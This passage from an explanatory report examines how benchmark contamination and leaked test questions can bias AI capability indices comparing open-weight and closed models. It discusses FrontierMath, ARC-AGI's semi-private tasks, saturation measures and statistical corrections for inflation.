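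## Ways to make an index harder to bias

Since gaps are wider on held-out tests, one option is to build an index from held-out tests alone. Developers can't train on questions they have never seen, so this would block the most direct form of contamination, but it would also make the index harder to check. Outsiders could recalculate Soofi S's lead because the test, the scores and the training data were all public. With a secret test, they would have had to take the evaluator's word.

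Running a held-out test also exposes its questions. Truong, Wang and colleagues point out in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that every query to a model's online service contains the full question, which the company could keep. Evaluators can run open-weight models on their own machines but have to send the questions for a closed model to its developer, so closed developers see more of them. Avoiding an open-weight developer's service can also make the score less precise. Epoch AI reports in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* that it ran DeepSeek-V3.2 on another company's servers for data security. So many requests failed that Epoch AI scored the model on 100 randomly chosen problems instead of 290, which raises the standard error by about 70 percent.

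### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Some developers have much better access to held-out questions than others. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024 as a set of unpublished problems. On December 20, OpenAI announced its o3 model and claimed it scored 25 percent on the benchmark. A new version of the benchmark's paper, released the same day, included an acknowledgment of OpenAI's support. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known of OpenAI's involvement, and most people had expected the questions to stay fully private.

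Epoch AI confirmed in its reply, *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. OpenAI had the problems and solutions, but Epoch AI was preparing a set of 50 for which OpenAI would receive only the problems. Epoch AI had needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's role. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI called the lack of transparency a mistake and said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the material.

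Commenters on the post objected that such a promise leaves room for hill-climbing. OpenAI could run the test on many small or unfinished models and keep whatever changes raised the score, while a rival that learned only its final score could not. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its result accurately. But he said Epoch AI could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on the holdout set, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

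Epoch AI has since published such comparisons for newer models. The comparisons use the first version of the benchmark. OpenAI had the solutions to 237 of that version's 290 unpublished problems in Tiers 1–3, the main part, and to 28 of the 48 in the harder Tier 4. The table combines results from Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* and *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Problems | Solved, OpenAI had the solutions | Solved, held out |
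|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1–3 | 52% | 42% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 25% | 55% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 18% | 50% |

On Tiers 1–3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored 10 points higher on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had than on the 53 held-out problems. With so few problems held out, that difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, so the result is compatible with both no inflation and 20 points of it. OpenAI also had the text of those 53 problems, so the comparison would miss any benefit from practicing on them without solutions. On Tier 4, both models scored higher on the held-out problems, which is the opposite of what a leak would cause, but those problems may be easier. Scores from other developers' models, which have had access to neither set, would help show whether they are.

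### ARC-AGI's semi-private questions

ARC-AGI, a series of abstract puzzle tests, divides its tasks by how widely they are shared. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 400 public training tasks, 120 semi-private tasks and 120 private ones in ARC-AGI-2. The foundation behind the test uses the semi-private tasks to score leading models, including closed ones, through commercial services. Only a few trusted parties can see the fully private tasks, which are used to rank entries in a competition. The most secure tasks therefore don't help compare closed models with open-weight ones.

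ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain the semi-private tasks, and it turns off web search during tests. It still expects some leakage over time, so it releases a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also tracks the difference between scores on public and semi-private tasks. Developers can practice on the public tasks, so if semi-private scores catch up with public ones, the semi-private set may have leaked.

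This warning sign is ambiguous because the difference also shrinks when a model nears full marks on both sets, and because the two sets aren't equally hard. When ARC Prize verifies outside submissions, it accepts a difference of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3, where it expects the semi-private score to be higher.

### Whether secrecy keeps a test useful

Private tests may saturate as fast as public ones. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined 60 text benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, meaning they no longer separated the best models well. It found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private tests. A test's age and a small number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation, although the trend with age was not statistically significant by itself.

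Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent saturation, which is fair, but only four of the 60 tests were private. That is too few to rule out a large difference. The study also leaves open whether private tests are less inflated, because it measured how tightly the top scores cluster:

saturation = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference.

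To keep very large tests from dominating, the researchers calculate the standard error as if a test of n questions had only √n. Suppose the five best models score between 60 and 64 percent on a test of 500 questions, which gives a saturation value of 0.93. If a leak then adds 15 points to every score, the range becomes 75 to 79 percent and the saturation value falls only to 0.90, even though the scores are now badly inflated. If the leak had reached only the best of the five models, the five scores would have spread out and the test would have looked less saturated.

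### Private content and public design

Truong and colleagues propose that evaluators keep a benchmark's questions and answers private but publish what the test is supposed to measure and the evidence that it does so. Their proposal follows the example of the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The College Board keeps the questions in use secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades.

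None of the AI benchmarks examined fully meets this standard. Stanford's HELM publishes almost everything, which exposes it to contamination. Scale AI keeps the questions behind its SEAL leaderboards secret, but it also sells training data, so its customers may have trained their models on similar tasks. Publishing a benchmark's design would reveal such a conflict of interest only if the design stated who wrote the test and who pays them.

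Developers can also learn from a published design what kind of task to practice. And Truong and colleagues are unclear about whether an index's weights should be public. They class the rule for combining scores as content, which they would hide, but elsewhere they call for publishing scoring methods. Hiding the weights would make it harder for developers to concentrate on the tests that count most, but it would also have prevented anyone from calculating that GPQA Diamond accounted for two thirds of Soofi S's lead.

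### Replacing old tests

New questions have had less time to spread into training data, but good ones are expensive. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe a score as

score = quality + systematic bias + noise / validity.

A benchmark becomes less valid as its questions become too easy or too familiar. Only questions near the limit of what the best models can do still separate them, and few experts can write those. Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of a question rises ever more steeply with its difficulty, so keeping a benchmark valid gets more expensive as models improve. Their formula also shows that adding more questions of the same exposed kind would reduce noise but leave the systematic bias from contamination in place.

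Replacing a test also breaks comparisons over time, as when Artificial Analysis moved its Intelligence Index from version 4 to version 5. Suppose a closed model scores 90 percent and an open-weight model 85 on a test with a weight of 10 percent. If the index maker replaces it with a harder test on which they score 50 and 30, the gap widens by 1.5 index points, although neither model has changed.

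Correcting a test can have a similar effect. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath, whose scores feed into the ECI. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42 percent of the problems. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12. The errors may have survived partly because the problems were secret, so few outsiders could read them. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that scores rose while rankings stayed broadly similar, but Epoch AI at first rescored only selected notable models.

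A fitted index can treat the old and new versions as separate benchmarks and link them through models with scores on both. But if leaks in the old test inflated the linking models' ability estimates, the new test will look harder than it is, and every model tested only on the new version will get an ability estimate that is too high. The error cancels out when comparing two of these models, but not when comparing one of them with an older model that the leak did not affect. Rerunning many old models on the new version, both those the leak affected and those it did not, would reduce the problem. This is easier for open-weight models, because developers often withdraw old closed ones.

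### Fixing the rules and publishing the evidence

An evaluator can still choose which results to publish even if its questions are fresh or secret. It can prevent this selection by committing to the tests and settings in advance and then publishing every run. CAISI committed to its benchmarks in advance. ARC Prize reports a single run rather than the best of several, and its deadline for publishing is 30 days after a model's release, or 30 days after the test if the model is already public. Sponsors can't delay a result. If ARC Prize can't complete a test at one of a model's reasoning levels, it says so and explains why.

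Fixed settings can become unsuitable as models change. In November 2025, Epoch AI raised FrontierMath's token limit tenfold because models were increasingly reaching it. It then reran only some recent, strong models, so some older ones kept scores from the lower limit. This can make the lag between closed and open-weight models look too short. An older closed model might have matched today's open-weight model with more tokens, but because its recorded score is lower, the lag is measured from a later closed model.

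These rules bind only the evaluator. A developer can still test ten versions privately and submit the best.

Ganhotra proposes making more of the evidence behind each score public, under the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would describe how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, how the benchmark's makers checked for leaks and how much uncertainty remains. The leaderboard would also show a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest, so an index maker could recalculate the capability gap from those tasks.

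Ganhotra would apply the same standard to developers' internal tests. When OpenAI announced GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1 percent on an internal coding benchmark, up from 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4, but did not describe how it had built or checked the benchmark.

A full audit trail is hard to combine with a held-out test, because publishing a verdict on each task can reveal the task. Esposito and Zhang distinguish between transparency about procedures, which makes a benchmark more trustworthy, and transparency about individual questions, which gradually makes it less useful. The maker of a held-out test could still publish how many tasks reviewers rejected and why.

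### What an index maker can compute

An index maker can check how much a gap depends on any one benchmark by recomputing it with each benchmark left out in turn. The table shows the results for Soofi S's lead over Nemotron 3 Nano, using the same published scores as before and weighting the remaining four benchmarks equally.

| Component left out | Soofi S's lead in index points |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
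| Code | 6.6 |
| GSM8K | 7.4 |
| GPQA Diamond | 2.5 |
| English aggregate | 6.7 |
| German aggregate | 6.0 |

An auditor with this table would investigate GPQA Diamond first. But the table can't prove a leak, and leaving out one test at a time misses inflation that affects all of them. Each refit of the ECI also changes its scale, because the distance between the two anchor models depends on which tests are included. Reporting the lag next to the gap helps because stretching the scale doesn't change the lag.

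Leaving out whole categories can reverse a gap, even without contamination, when models have different strengths. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.1 166 to 164 on the ECI but trailed it 164 to 167 on software engineering tests, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*.

For the gap between open-weight and closed models, the most useful split is between public and held-out tests. Suppose the best closed model leads by 5 ECI points on public tests and by 9 on held-out ones. An index maker can include this difference in the fit by adding a term for inflation:

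expected score = σ(slope × (ability + inflation × public − difficulty)).

Here "public" is 1 for a public test and 0 for a held-out one, and each group of developers has its own inflation value. The index maker can't estimate both values from the scores, because equal inflation in both groups would look the same as easier public tests. The index maker therefore sets the closed group's inflation to zero and estimates how much more the open-weight group has. Correcting the gap requires only this difference. In the example, the excess inflation is 4 points and the corrected gap is 9. A fit without the extra term would give a gap between 5 and 9, depending on how much influence each kind of test has.

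The same scores could arise without any inflation. Suppose the public tests are mostly exam questions, on which open-weight models really are 5 points behind, and the held-out tests are long agent tasks, on which they are 9 points behind. The fit would again estimate 4 points of inflation and match the data just as well. Testing more models would make that estimate more precise without correcting it. The WeirdML team's comparison has this weakness, because all three of its reasoning benchmarks were private.

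The term can separate inflation from real skill only if the public and held-out tests measure the same ability. One way to ensure this is to write a large set of questions and publish a random half. The halves then require the same skills and are equally hard on average. If scores drop more from the published half to the hidden half for open-weight models than for closed models, exposure to the published half is the likely reason.

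Such a comparison needs many questions. With a split like the one in the first version of FrontierMath's Tiers 1–3, the gap between two models' differences would have a standard error of about 11 points if their errors were independent. Averaging over twenty benchmarks split the same way would reduce it to about 2.4 points.

Even a random split leaves two sources of error. Closed developers may have seen the hidden questions when evaluators tested their models. If this raised their held-out scores by the equivalent of 2 ECI points, the estimate of open-weight inflation would be 2 points too high. Training on questions of the same type is harder to correct for, because it can raise scores on both halves equally, as it did when researchers fine-tuned Olmo 3 on MuSR. The estimated inflation could then be close to zero even if open-weight developers had trained heavily for the test. Detecting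 that would take held-out tests of the same ability in a different form, and the index maker would again have to judge whether they measured the same ability.
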